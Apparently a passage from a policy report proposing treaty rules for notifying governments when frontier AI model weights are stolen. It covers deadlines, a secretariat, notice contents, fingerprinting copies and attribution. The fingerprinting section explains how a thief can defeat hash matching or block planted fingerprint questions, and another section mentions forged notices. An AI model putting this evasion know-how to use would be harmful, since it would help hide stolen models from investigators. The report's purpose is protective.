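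Giving the government 48 hours in total is stricter than the health regulations, which allow 72. Health officials may have to identify a disease, whereas officials assessing a weight breach would mostly check whether the model is on a list they have already agreed. For models not on the list, they would have to find out whether foreign hospitals or banks rely on them, so 72 hours would be fairer. If the evidence still falls short of reasonable grounds at the deadline, the government would send nothing and set a date to review the case.

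In the example, the developer would send its early warning by 12 March. The states most closely concerned would hear by 14 March and all others by 18 March.

| Compared with | First notice comes earlier by | Of which from starting the clock at suspicion | Of which from shorter limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and health regulations | 29 days | 14 days | 15 days |
| EU code and health regulations | 19 days | 14 days | 5 days |
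| RAISE Act and health regulations | 17 days | 14 days | 3 days |

Where the company's time limit is already short, starting the clock earlier saves more time than shortening the limit further. Negotiators debating 24 or 72 hours would be focusing on the smaller part of the delay. The 14 days are an assumption, though, and an earlier start would save almost no time if a developer confirmed a theft overnight.

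A reporting deadline cannot shorten the ten days the developer took to notice anything. A thief with chips ready could have been running the model since 1 March, before any warning went out. The warning would still help other laboratories and the operators of hospitals and power grids, because a thief needs time to find targets and prepare attacks.

The early warning due within 24 hours is a few sentences long, and someone other than the lead investigator can send it. Developers may object that the deadline pulls their best security staff off the intrusion to write reports, but that complaint was fair about long forms, not a warning this short.

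### Waiting while investigators watch the intruder

Investigators sometimes watch an intruder without stopping him, to learn which other machines he controls, where he sends the files and who else he has robbed. If he realises they have found him, he may delete the evidence and return by a route they don't know about. A notice to a hundred governments could tip him off, particularly if he works for one of them.

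This argument is strongest while the developer can watch the intruder without losing more weights, for instance by blocking large transfers or replacing the real files with worthless ones. Once a full copy has left, watching may still identify the thief, but each day without a warning leaves other laboratories open to the same method. If the intruder is still copying weights, the developer should stop the copying, even if investigators want to learn more.

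American securities rules are one model for allowing delays while limiting their length. A listed company must tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material. The attorney general can postpone this by 30 days if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and can extend the delay for further limited periods. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved a delay in May and another in June, and the company disclosed the theft on 12 July, 84 days after learning of it.

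Those delays applied to public announcements. A confidential notice between governments is less likely to alert a thief, so the treaty can be stricter about delay. The developer's report to its own government should never be delayed, because investigators need it. The first notice to other states should not be delayed either, except to a state under suspicion, because the investigation depends on logs and servers that the receiving states have. Those states could agree to keep the notice secret for a time.

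Only the notice to all parties could then be delayed. A minister could postpone it by seven days at a time, twice at most, and would have to record the reasons in writing. The delay would end immediately if someone used the copy in an attack or tried the same method on another laboratory. In the example, the last states would hear by 1 April. Under California's limit, they could hear eleven days later than that, even with no delay for investigators.

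Governments with large intelligence services will probably say that two weeks is too short, and for some operations they will be right. Spies may watch a foreign service's network for months, and a notice could reveal their access. But if a treaty allowed delay for as long as an operation was useful, the states with the best intelligence would rarely have to report on time.

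## Choosing between a central secretariat and direct contact

Officials who decide to report a theft can notify other governments directly or send the notice to a secretariat, a permanent international body that checks notices and passes them on. Either way, each state needs a point of contact, a national office that sends and receives notices around the clock. Governments already use both routes for nuclear, health and cyber incidents.

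### How a message travels today

States report nuclear thefts to each other directly. Each party to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM) must tell the others who its point of contact is, either itself or through the IAEA. After a theft, the state phones or writes to the contacts of the states it thinks the theft concerns. No one else handles the messages, so there may be no complete record of which states were told what. The convention also doesn't require contacts to answer at night, and an out-of-date phone number could delay the warning by hours.

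The Early Notification Convention is stricter because it requires the national contacts, and one at the IAEA, to be available continuously. Officials report an accident by filling in a standard form on a secure IAEA website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies. The agency's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna has staff on call day and night. They check with the country's contact point that the message is genuine, post it and alert the other contacts. The IAEA also runs regular exercises to test whether the contacts respond.

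For disease outbreaks, a country's national focal point writes to a WHO contact point, normally in the regional office. WHO staff assess the report and may ask for more information. They then post what other countries need to know on the Event Information Site, which is closed to the public but open to every focal point. Unlike the IAEA, which must pass every accident notice on to all parties, WHO decides what to post and when, which can take time. In the Wuhan case, WHO posted its alert to other countries on 5 January 2020, two days after Chinese officials had sent it information.

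In the European Union, member states contact each other directly, and a secretariat mostly organises their cooperation. Suppose hackers attack an Irish data centre that French hospitals use. The data centre's operator reports the attack, within the deadlines set by the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, to Ireland's computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which helps organisations deal with attacks. Irish officials then warn France and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. All member states' response teams can also share technical details, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, through the CSIRTs network. ENISA provides the network's secretariat, but the teams can talk to each other without it.

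If an attack overwhelms one country or seriously affects at least two, a second network, EU-CyCLONe, joins the response. It connects the officials who manage cyber crises and advise ministers. After a weight breach, states would need both kinds of contact, because engineers at other laboratories need to know how the thief got in and ministers need to know what the stolen model can do.

The UN's Global Points of Contact Directory, which opened in May 2024, is much simpler. A state can name a diplomatic contact and a technical contact for serious cyber incidents, and more than 100 states have done so. If one of them traces an attack to servers in another, its officials can look up the right person and contact them directly. The UN's disarmament office keeps the list and periodically sends test messages for the contacts to acknowledge, but it doesn't handle the real messages. A reply to a test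 shows that someone reads the inbox, but not that they could get a warning to a minister outside working hours.

### What each route does well

| | Direct contact | Secretariat |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching three states | One call each | Slower, because staff check the message first |
| Reaching 100 states | Many hours of calls | One posting |
| Leaks | The sender chooses whom to trust | More people see the notice, and its archive is worth hacking |
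| Checking the notice | Each recipient does its own | One team does it for everyone |
| Small states | May hear late or not at all | Hear when everyone else does |
| Rivals | Works only if both sides answer | Still works when they refuse to talk |

Direct contact is faster only when there are few recipients. If a call takes 15 minutes, an official needs 45 minutes to warn three governments but 25 hours to warn 100. Five officials could split the 100 calls and finish in five hours, but they would probably give different countries slightly different accounts, whereas a secretariat sends everyone the same text.

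The risk of a leak also depends mostly on the number of recipients. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a notice, independently of the others. With five recipients, the chance of a leak is about 5%. Adding a secretariat raises it to about 6%, while sending the notice to 100 governments raises it to 63%. The real figures are unknown, and a secretariat is probably a more attractive target than most governments because it would store every country's notices. Still, a government that fears leaks has more reason to worry about a long list of recipients than about a secretariat.

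A secretariat can confirm that a notice really came from the government named on it, as the IAEA did with Mexico's report of the stolen cobalt source. This would be valuable for notices about model weights, because a forged notice could be part of an attack. Someone could imitate an official's voice, report a theft that never happened, and ask another laboratory for its server logs. Calling back on a registered number would defeat most such attempts. Governments can make that call themselves, but a small ministry that has never received a notice may not think to do so.

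Confirming that someone copied the weights is much harder, because the evidence is in the developer's logs. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 study by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the London think tank Chatham House, says that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts, warns that regulators rarely have both the skill to interpret what developers disclose and the legal authority to act on it. An international office would have even less authority over a developer, so it should confirm who sent a notice and ask about missing or contradictory details, but not certify that the theft took place.

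The case for a secretariat is strongest for small states. A government with no frontier developer, no large data centres and few allies has little to offer in return for an early call, so it depends on the sender's goodwill. If a secretariat posts notices on a shared website, that government sees them when larger countries do, but it still needs someone on duty to read them. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five full-time employees. Small countries could share a regional contact point, or use an office that already takes emergency calls about nuclear accidents or disease.

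### What the United States and China have agreed

The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China, which would give the two countries with the most advanced models a direct channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The proposal did not include chip export controls. The governments had just held an AI dialogue, though President Trump was publicly rejecting new guardrails at the time (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

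The two governments agreed within days, during President Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and China's State Council used the same words with "AI" in place of "SI". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

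ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Durability would matter for weight breaches because a channel that depends on two presidents getting on could fail when it is most needed.

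It is much less clear how the AI channel will work. A week after the announcements, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described it as something Washington would propose, so the two sides had probably agreed to have a channel before agreeing on its details. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries had agreed on a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that he wanted each country to be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident with one of its own models. But it found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

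The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November doesn't seem to have settled this. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent mainly reported that the two leaders agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions. The Reuters report of his remarks does not mention the incident channel (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The leaders can next discuss it at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

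A theft of an American model would fit Bessent's description of an incident involving one side's own models. But Chinese intelligence would be an obvious suspect, and Washington would be reluctant to tell Beijing what its investigators had found. The channel would be more useful if a criminal group took the model. If the group used it to attack Chinese power companies, and Chinese investigators recognised the model's way of writing code, they might conclude that the US government was behind the attack. A warning sent beforehand, with enough detail to show that the copy was outside American control, would make that mistake less likely. Bessent says one purpose of the wider dialogue is to avoid misunderstandings.

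Older channels between rivals show that a direct line is useful only if both governments choose to use it. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to also handle cyber incidents through their nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange arms control messages around the clock. The Obama administration used that link in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interfering in the presidential election. But after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

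A channel for warnings about weights should therefore connect two duty offices that exchange routine messages every day, so that answering becomes a habit rather than a political decision. A group of government experts at the UN concluded in 2021 that a state can acknowledge a notice about a cyber incident without accepting its contents. Applying the same rule to weights would also help, because Chinese officials could then confirm that they had received an American warning without conceding anything about who stole the model.

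Even a well-run channel between Washington and Beijing would leave out other countries. If thieves stole an American model and used it to attack hospitals in Brazil, neither government would have to tell Brazil.

### Telling a few states first and the rest through a secretariat

The staged timetable proposed earlier suits using both routes. The government would directly contact the states most closely concerned within 48 hours, and give the secretariat the short notice for all parties by the sixth day.

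The Early Notification Convention already allows something similar, since a state may warn affected countries directly if it also notifies the IAEA. But it requires both notices at once. For model weights, a gap of a few days between the two notices gives the developer time to secure its remaining copies.

The general notice may never reach the secretariat, because a government that has already warned its allies has the help it wants and little reason to tell anyone else. Any state that received the direct notice could therefore be required to ask the secretariat after six days whether the general notice had arrived. Allies may be reluctant to embarrass each other, but if several received the direct notice, only one of them needs to ask.

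As another safeguard, the government could send the secretariat a digital fingerprint of the direct notice, a short code computed from its full text, at the same time as it sends the notice itself. Nobody can work out a long notice from its fingerprint, particularly if the sender adds some random characters to the text. In a later dispute, the government would produce the notice, and the secretariat could confirm that it matched the code and the date. Because the arrival of a code would itself suggest that something had happened, every party could send one each week, using a meaningless text in quiet weeks.

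Some governments will prefer direct contact alone because it is cheap and leaves them in control. They can point out that a secretariat may lose members or money. The United States, for example, gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO a year later. That risk is a good reason to make sure direct contact still works if the secretariat fails. But without a secretariat, most countries would again depend on one government's view of whether a theft or leak affected them.

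Sending every notice to the secretariat first would treat states more equally, but it would add a step when a host state could be preserving logs or protecting another copy of the model. If the secretariat took two days to assess a notice, as WHO did with the information on Wuhan, the states best placed to help would lose those days.

### Who could run the secretariat

The organisation with the most relevant knowledge is the network of government institutes that test AI models. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members know how to compare a stolen model with the best open-weight one. The UK's institute, for example, ran the hacking tests in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets. But the network began with ten members, not including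 China, and it works on testing methods rather than emergencies.

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give their own institutes money and formal powers to respond to an AI crisis. An institute with those powers could be a good technical point of contact for its country, but it would be a poor choice as the only one, because researchers who test models may not know which official can warn hospitals.

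A UN body could include both the United States and China. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that any international institution is yet suited to managing an AI crisis, and find that the UN lacks the necessary speed and technical capacity. The UN has recently set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, but neither is a round-the-clock alert service. This criticism applies less to a secretariat that only confirms and forwards short notices. That work needs reliable staff and a secure website, and the states could do the technical analysis themselves.

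The UN's cyber directory is the quickest place to start, because governments have already named people to contact. They could add an AI contact to each entry without building a new system. Someone else would still have to receive the general notice, call the sender back and alert the other parties, because the directory's managers don't do this. The EU's networks can do more, but they wouldn't cover a model stolen in California and used in Brazil, because neither the United States nor Brazil is a member.

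A new office would have exactly the duties that the treaty gave it. Keeping two people on duty at all times would take 336 staff hours a week, so the office would need about ten full-time staff, plus cover for holidays and illness. It would cost little compared with a frontier model. Negotiating its location, budget and staff nationalities could take much longer than hiring the staff. The case studies in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* also suggest that countries respond better to a crisis when they can use existing institutions and expertise.

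The most practical choice is probably a small unit inside the UN that uses the existing directory and has its own duty staff. It would handle only the short notices, so governments would not have to trust it with the details of an investigation. The testing institutes could help it check a notice's claims about a model's abilities. The unit could later keep a database of past breaches too. This would fit the call at The Future Society's meeting for international bodies to develop or encourage shared records of AI incidents.

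Governments could test this before any treaty exists. One night, without warning, the unit would send every contact an invented report of a stolen model and ask for the name of the official who would warn the country's hospitals. It could then publish how many contacts answered within an hour and how many could name the official.

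## Writing the notice without giving away secrets

A notice is most useful to a partner government if it names the stolen model, describes what the model can do, explains how the thief got in and lists what to look for. Disclosing any of these facts can also do damage. Another thief could reuse the method, the developer could lose customers, and a detail that came from a spy could show the thief where the spy works.

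Suppose an intelligence service finds the stolen files on a server abroad. If the notice includes the server's address or a file name that the thief made up, he will know that someone has been inside his network. Citing only "reasonable grounds" reveals much less to him, but leaves other governments with nothing to check.

The risk to other laboratories can be just as direct. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026), which covers reports of software flaws, warns that in rare cases a report contains enough information for someone with limited skills to build an attack without further research.

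### What existing rules let a state keep back

Under Article 6 of the CPPNM, a state that receives information in confidence must protect it, and may pass it to third parties only if the sender agrees. A state can also refuse to give information if its national law forbids disclosure, or if disclosure would jeopardise its security or the physical protection of nuclear material and facilities. The text published by the Centre for International Law names nobody who can overrule a refusal or release the information without the sender's consent. A government could create a new ground for refusing by passing a secrecy law.

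Because the convention doesn't define "third parties", its consent rule might require a government that learned of a weight theft in confidence to get the sender's permission before warning its own hospitals. A treaty on weights should give that permission in advance for any information the hospitals need to protect themselves.

The Early Notification Convention separates the bare notice from the details. The bare notice includes the fact that an accident has happened, what kind it is, when it happened and, where appropriate, exactly where. The details, listed in Article 5, include the facility, the assumed or established cause, the characteristics of the release, the weather, and the protective measures outside the site. The state has to give only what it knows at the time and must add to it later, so it can't wait until it knows everything.

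The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) lets recipients use the details without restriction unless the notifying state gave them in confidence. Nobody can lift the confidentiality restriction, but it doesn't cover the bare notice, which the agency must pass to all parties. The agency must also give the details to any party that asks. Confidentiality therefore limits how governments use the information but does not entitle the notifying state to withhold it, and the convention contains no security exception.

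The health regulations let an international body overrule a state. WHO may use what a state tells it to assess an outbreak and offer help, but normally can't make the information generally available to other states without agreement. Article 11 lifts this limit in several situations, as set out in the World Health Organization's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024):

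- WHO has declared an international emergency.
- WHO has confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries.
- There is evidence that control measures are unlikely to stop the spread, or that the state lacks the capacity to carry them out.
- The movement of people or goods requires international control measures immediately.

WHO must consult the state before sharing the information, but doesn't need its consent. If a state turns down WHO's offer to work together on an outbreak and the risk is large enough, WHO should tell other states what it knows. Before the 2024 amendments, the regulations only permitted this.

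The ground about control measures would nearly always be met for weights, because nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. A secretariat with WHO's powers could therefore share almost anything it held. Governments would respond by telling it less, which is another reason to give it only the short notice.

*Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), the EU cybersecurity law known as NIS2, protects companies' and governments' confidential information differently. Authorities may exchange confidential business information only where necessary, and only as much as the purpose requires. But a national authority can inform the public about an incident, or require the company to do so, if this would help prevent or handle an incident or is otherwise in the public interest. It must consult the company first, but the company cannot veto the disclosure. A government need not supply any information whose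 disclosure would harm its essential security interests, and the directive has no procedure for overruling it.

Response teams use a simpler system among themselves, the Traffic Light Protocol. The sender puts one of these labels on a message to show how far it may travel:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
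| AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The definitions come from the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* by FIRST, an international association of response teams. A national team's "clients" include the organisations it serves, so the team could pass an AMBER message to a hospital. Only the sender can allow wider sharing, even in an emergency, and the protocol has no penalty for ignoring a label.

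The labels are also unsuitable for state secrets. The protocol is meant for sensitive but unclassified information, according to *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a guide from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. Officials would have to keep classified information out of the notice, even if they learned of the theft from a classified source.

### A notice in three parts

The form below divides the facts among three groups of recipients. One group, the technical teams, consists of national response teams and the security staff of other frontier developers.

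| Field | Recipients | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Reference number and contact | All parties | Almost nothing |
| Theft or leak, suspected or confirmed | All parties | That the developer has noticed |
| Dates when the developer first suspected the breach and told its government | All parties | How long the thief went unnoticed |
| Name of the model, if it is on the market | All parties | Whose security failed |
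| What the model can do without safeguards | All parties | What a copy is worth to a buyer |
| Protective steps to take | All parties | Which attacks the government fears most |
| What the state is withholding, why and until when | All parties | That there may be a secret source or an investigation |
| Name and developer of an unreleased model | Concerned states | The developer's unannounced progress |
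| General method, such as a bribed employee or a software flaw | Concerned states | Which kind of attack works |
| Data centres and servers involved | Concerned states | Where other copies are, and which of the thief's servers investigators know about |
| Help requested | Concerned states | What investigators can't find out alone |
| The exact flaw and how the thief used it | Technical teams | Enough to repeat the theft |
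| Traces of the thief's tools | Technical teams | Which tools he should replace |
| Fingerprints of the weight files | Technical teams | A way for buyers to check that a copy is genuine |

There is no field for a suspect, because accusing a state raises separate problems.

The notice to all parties could carry the GREEN label, so that governments can warn their hospitals and power companies without posting it online. AMBER would suit the notice to the concerned states, which may have to tell a data centre what to preserve. The technical details should be AMBER+STRICT, because other developers would receive them directly and could fix the same flaw without passing the details on.

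A sharing label limits who sees the information but not what they do with it. An engineer could follow the label and still alert the thief by connecting to his server to see whether it is running. The technical part of the notice should also carry a label from the Permissible Actions Protocol, a companion scheme that response teams use to restrict such actions.

Developers will object most to the field that names the model. The case for including it is that a hospital can't tell whether it relies on a stolen model without the name. Leaving the name out may not protect the developer, because so few companies make frontier models that a notice from the United States would put all of them under suspicion, including those with no breach. But nobody outside the developer relies on an unreleased model, so its name can be shared only with the concerned states.

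If the model in the earlier example of a theft on 1 March was still unreleased, the notice to all parties on 18 March might read:

> A developer suspects that a general-purpose AI model it has not released was stolen. It first suspected the theft on 11 March and told us on 12 March. Without safeguards, the model is clearly better than any open-weight model at finding and exploiting flaws in common software. It is no better at helping to make biological weapons. Hospitals, banks and power companies should install security updates as soon as they appear and check who has remote access to their systems. We are withholding the method of the theft because other developers are still fixing the flaw. We will review this decision by 1 April.

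A health ministry could act on this notice the same day. The thief learns that the developer has noticed him and that he will soon be unable to use the same flaw, but not what investigators know about him.

### Recognising a copy

Police who seize a server full of unlabelled files need a way to tell whether one of the files is the stolen model. The simplest is a hash, the kind of fingerprint suggested earlier for proving what a notice contained. Two identical files always have the same hash, but if even one weight out of a trillion changes, the hash is completely different.

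A thief can therefore prevent an exact match without meaning to. Saving the model in another file format changes the hash even though every weight stays the same. Rounding the weights to make the model smaller changes nearly all of them, and further training can do the same.

Developers can make the match less fragile by hashing each table of numbers in a model separately, instead of hashing each file. These hashes still match after someone saves the model in a new format. Some may also match after abliteration, which edits only part of the model, but none would match after the numbers are rounded.

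Researchers have developed looser comparisons that cope with such changes. *SELF* (2025) computes a fingerprint from mathematical properties of the weights. It linked the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 to six models made from it by further training, some of which an earlier method missed. It also recognised copies with some of the weights removed. *FNF* (2026) compares which parts of two models become active together on the same input. It can identify a copy even after the thief has rearranged the weights and changed the model's dimensions.

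These results are encouraging, but the Llama model has less than a hundredth as many weights as a one-trillion-weight model. Both methods also require investigators to see inside the suspect model, so they would help with a copy on a seized server but not with one that a foreign intelligence service runs in its own data centre.

A mark planted in a model before the theft is usually a secret question to which only that model gives a particular answer. Investigators can check for the mark without having the weights, so they could use it if the thief sold access to the model. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), such marks still worked after compression, and most survived further training on two public data sets. But a thief who learned the question could block it, so the developer should leave the question out of the notice and offer to test suspect models itself.

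A developer could also invent a match to get a competitor into trouble, and *SELF* includes false claims among the attacks it considers. To prevent this, developers could give the secretariat a hash of each fingerprint when they finish training a model. After a theft, the secretariat could confirm that the fingerprint existed before the dispute and had not changed since.

### When a state says that security forbids it

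A carefully designed form is arguably pointless if the treaty also has a security exception. Almost any theft of a frontier model involves national security, so under a clause like Article 6 of the CPPNM, a government could send nothing and claim that admitting the theft would itself endanger the country.

If an agreement had no written exception for secrets, governments would probably claim an unwritten one, which would have no limits. The Early Notification Convention has no such exception. The nuclear powers accepted it, but it does not require them to report weapons accidents, and France still claimed an implicit right to withhold information.

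A better reply is to allow the exception but limit what it covers. The closest model is the European Union's *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform* (2024), part of the Cyber Resilience Act. The act requires companies that make software or connected devices to report severe security incidents and any flaws that attackers are exploiting. A national response team receives the report and normally forwards it without delay to its counterparts wherever the product is available.

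The team may hold a report back, but it must immediately give the EU agency ENISA its reasons and a date for release. Under the Commission's regulation, the team may withhold a report only if the risks of sharing it outweigh the benefits and labels such as the Traffic Light Protocol can't reduce those risks enough. The team also needs a specific ground, for example that the manufacturer expects a fix within 72 hours. If the fix doesn't arrive in time, the team must send the report on.

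In the most sensitive cases, such as when disclosure would harm a member state's essential interests, even ENISA doesn't see the full 72-hour report on a flaw. It learns only that the company has made a report, what the product is in general terms, the general nature of the attack, and that someone has cited security reasons for withholding the rest. If ENISA sees a risk to the whole EU market, it must recommend sharing the full report with the other national teams, but it can't order this.

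These rules are too new to show how often teams will hold reports back. The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (ENISA, *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, 2026). Three days later, Markovic confirmed that the platform was running (*ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026).

A treaty on weights could likewise list facts that a state may never withhold. The list should include the confirmed or probable breach, what the model can do, what others should do to protect themselves, and the fact that the state is withholding other information. None of these facts identifies a source or a security flaw.

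Even these facts could expose a spy if the developer has noticed nothing and the state knows of the theft only from someone inside the thief's organisation. The thief would then learn from any notice that he has an informer. The state can sometimes avoid this by telling the developer where to look, so that the notice can rest on traces the developer finds in its own logs. If there are no traces, the state could use the two-week postponement proposed earlier. After that, it would have to either give notice and endanger its informer or break the treaty, and some governments would protect the informer.

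Requiring written reasons makes the exception harder to abuse, and there is a legal precedent for it. In 2008 the International Court of Justice found that France had broken a treaty with Djibouti by refusing, without giving reasons, to send it a criminal case file. The treaty allowed refusals on security grounds but required reasons, and the court found that merely citing the security clause would not have been enough. A brief explanation lets a state show that it is refusing in good faith. The remedy can be weak, however. Djibouti got a declaration that France had broken the treaty, but it did not get the file.

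A state's reasons for withholding information can also reveal secrets. No government could tell a hundred others in writing that a detail would expose its informer, even if that were a good reason to leave it out. The notice could instead name one of a few agreed grounds, such as an unfixed flaw, an active investigation or a protected source. The full reasons would stay in the notifying state, where a judge or inspector with access to secrets would review them within a year and tell the other parties whether withholding the information was justified. Reviewers appointed by the government they are reviewing may be lenient, but officials who withhold information would still know that someone will read their reasons.

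For emergencies, the treaty could also borrow from the health regulations. If someone uses the copy in an attack, a concerned state that holds the details should be able to share what other victims need. It would ask the notifying state first, but could go ahead if it got no answer within 24 hours.

### Shareholders and leaked notices

A developer listed on an American stock exchange may have to announce a theft before most governments hear of it. American rules give the developer four business days, which can run out before the government's six-day deadline for notifying all parties. The announcement must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business, though it can leave out technical details that would hamper the response. The government should therefore make sure the general notice arrives before the announcement. Otherwise, governments of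 countries where many people use the model could learn of the theft from the financial news.

Sending the notice much earlier is also risky, because officials in a hundred governments would know something that investors don't, and some could sell shares. The notice should include a warning that trading on it is illegal in many countries. Developers will also fear lawsuits. Under NIS2, the mere act of reporting must not increase a company's liability, and a treaty could require the same of national laws. The company would still be liable for poor security.

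The notice to all parties will probably leak because it has so many recipients, so officials should write it as if the thief and the press will read it. If it does leak, the secretariat could publish the official text to correct rumours. WHO has a similar power when information about an outbreak is already public and people need a reliable account.

A leak of the technical details would be far more serious, and some recipients are riskier than others. The Commission's regulation lets a national team withhold a report from a particular counterpart that has been hacked or has inadequate security, until the counterpart has dealt with the problem. This rule is sensible for weights, but a government could use it as a pretext to exclude a rival. A government that withholds a report should have to tell the excluded team what the problem is, and should still send that country the notice to all parties.

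## Whether to name the suspected thief state

The notice form has no field for a suspect, but other governments will want to know who took the weights. Naming a suspect would usually delay the notice and would sometimes accuse the wrong state. A treaty should keep the name out of the notice and leave any accusation to a separate statement, which the notifying state makes only after questioning the suspected state.

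### Three meanings of attribution

Officials use the word "attribution" for three different things:

- Technical attribution links an intrusion to particular machines, tools and hackers. Investigators compare the intruder's code, servers and working hours with those of earlier attacks.
- Political attribution is a government's decision to hold another state responsible, in private or in public.
- Legal attribution establishes that the act counts as the state's own under international law, because its officials did it or because the hackers acted on its instructions or under its direction or control.

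The hack of the American software company SolarWinds shows how long it can take to formally blame a state. On 13 December 2020, the security firm FireEye revealed that hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's updates. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Russia five days later, but the next day President Trump suggested it might have been China. On 5 January 2021, four American agencies described the hackers as "likely Russian in origin". The United States and Britain formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service on 15 April, 123 days after the hack became public.

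The timetable proposed earlier, counted from 13 December, would have made the notice to all parties due on 19 December, the day Trump contradicted his secretary of state. Officials could have described the malicious code accurately that day but could not have agreed on which state to name.

Legal attribution takes longest. The International Court of Justice took more than two years to decide Nicaragua's case against the United States, ruling in 1986 that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels but that this did not make the rebels' acts attributable to it. A state that merely tolerates hackers is even further from being responsible for what they do, though it may be at fault for tolerating them.

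A legal claim also requires proof that the theft broke international law, which is uncertain for stolen weights. States disagree about when an intrusion violates sovereignty, as Kurosaki (2026) explains in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*. France and the African Union count any unauthorised access by another state as a violation. Most Western states require physical damage, loss of function or interference with government work, and copying weights usually causes none of these. Britain does not accept that a separate rule on sovereignty yet exists in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position. The United States could therefore know who stole an American model and still have no clear basis for calling the theft unlawful under international law. It could impose sanctions or indict the hackers, because those measures rest on American law.

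### What the UN norms and existing duties require

The UN's voluntary norms for cyber conduct come from groups of government experts. In 2015 the experts agreed that a state should consider all relevant information after an incident, including the wider context and the difficulty of attribution. They also said that states should substantiate their accusations, and that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government.

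The 2021 group listed what to weigh before reaching a conclusion: the technical evidence, the scale and impact, the wider context, and the results of consultations between the states concerned. It also agreed that telling a state about an attack from its territory does not imply that the state is responsible.

Neither group set a standard of proof or required states to publish their evidence, and Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that international law does not require publication either. A government could comply with the norms and still give outsiders little evidence to check. But the norms are a good reason not to accuse anyone within six days, and they do not prevent a state from reporting the theft without naming a suspect.

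None of the nuclear and health duties requires a state to name a culprit. Article 5 of the CPPNM requires a state to report the theft of nuclear material, but not to identify the thief. A separate article requires a state that detains a suspect to inform the other states with jurisdiction, but it applies to a person in custody, not a foreign government. Under the Early Notification Convention, the notifying state gives the "assumed or established cause" of an accident as far as it is relevant to the release. Under the health regulations, a state reports the source and type of the risk, so a government that suspected a deliberate poisoning would have to report the poison but would not have to say who it suspected.

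Among the cyber rules, NIS2 comes closest to requiring a name. A company must indicate in its early warning whether it suspects a malicious act, but it need not identify anyone. States can still volunteer a name under any of these rules, as Iraq did when it reported that terrorist groups had seized its uranium.

### The six Chinese companies

The most prominent recent accusation in AI concerns distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Distillation is not weight theft, but the case shows what can happen when a government publicly names a suspect.

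On 8 September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models since at least late 2024. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. They allege, for example, that Moonshot used large amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

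The agencies were more careful about the Chinese state. They wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is much weaker than saying that Beijing ordered the campaigns. American intelligence analysts normally use "likely" for a probability of 55% to 80%. If the agencies used it that way, they accepted at least a one-in-five chance that Beijing did not know. Even if Beijing certainly knew, that would fall well short of the direction or control that legal attribution requires.

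The passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models and skills that the companies targeted, but not the account records that tie the requests to the companies. The DeepSeek passage also seems to contain an error, because the agencies date the distillation of 12 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025 but include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. This may only be careless drafting, but an accused government can use such mistakes to cast doubt on the rest of the accusation.

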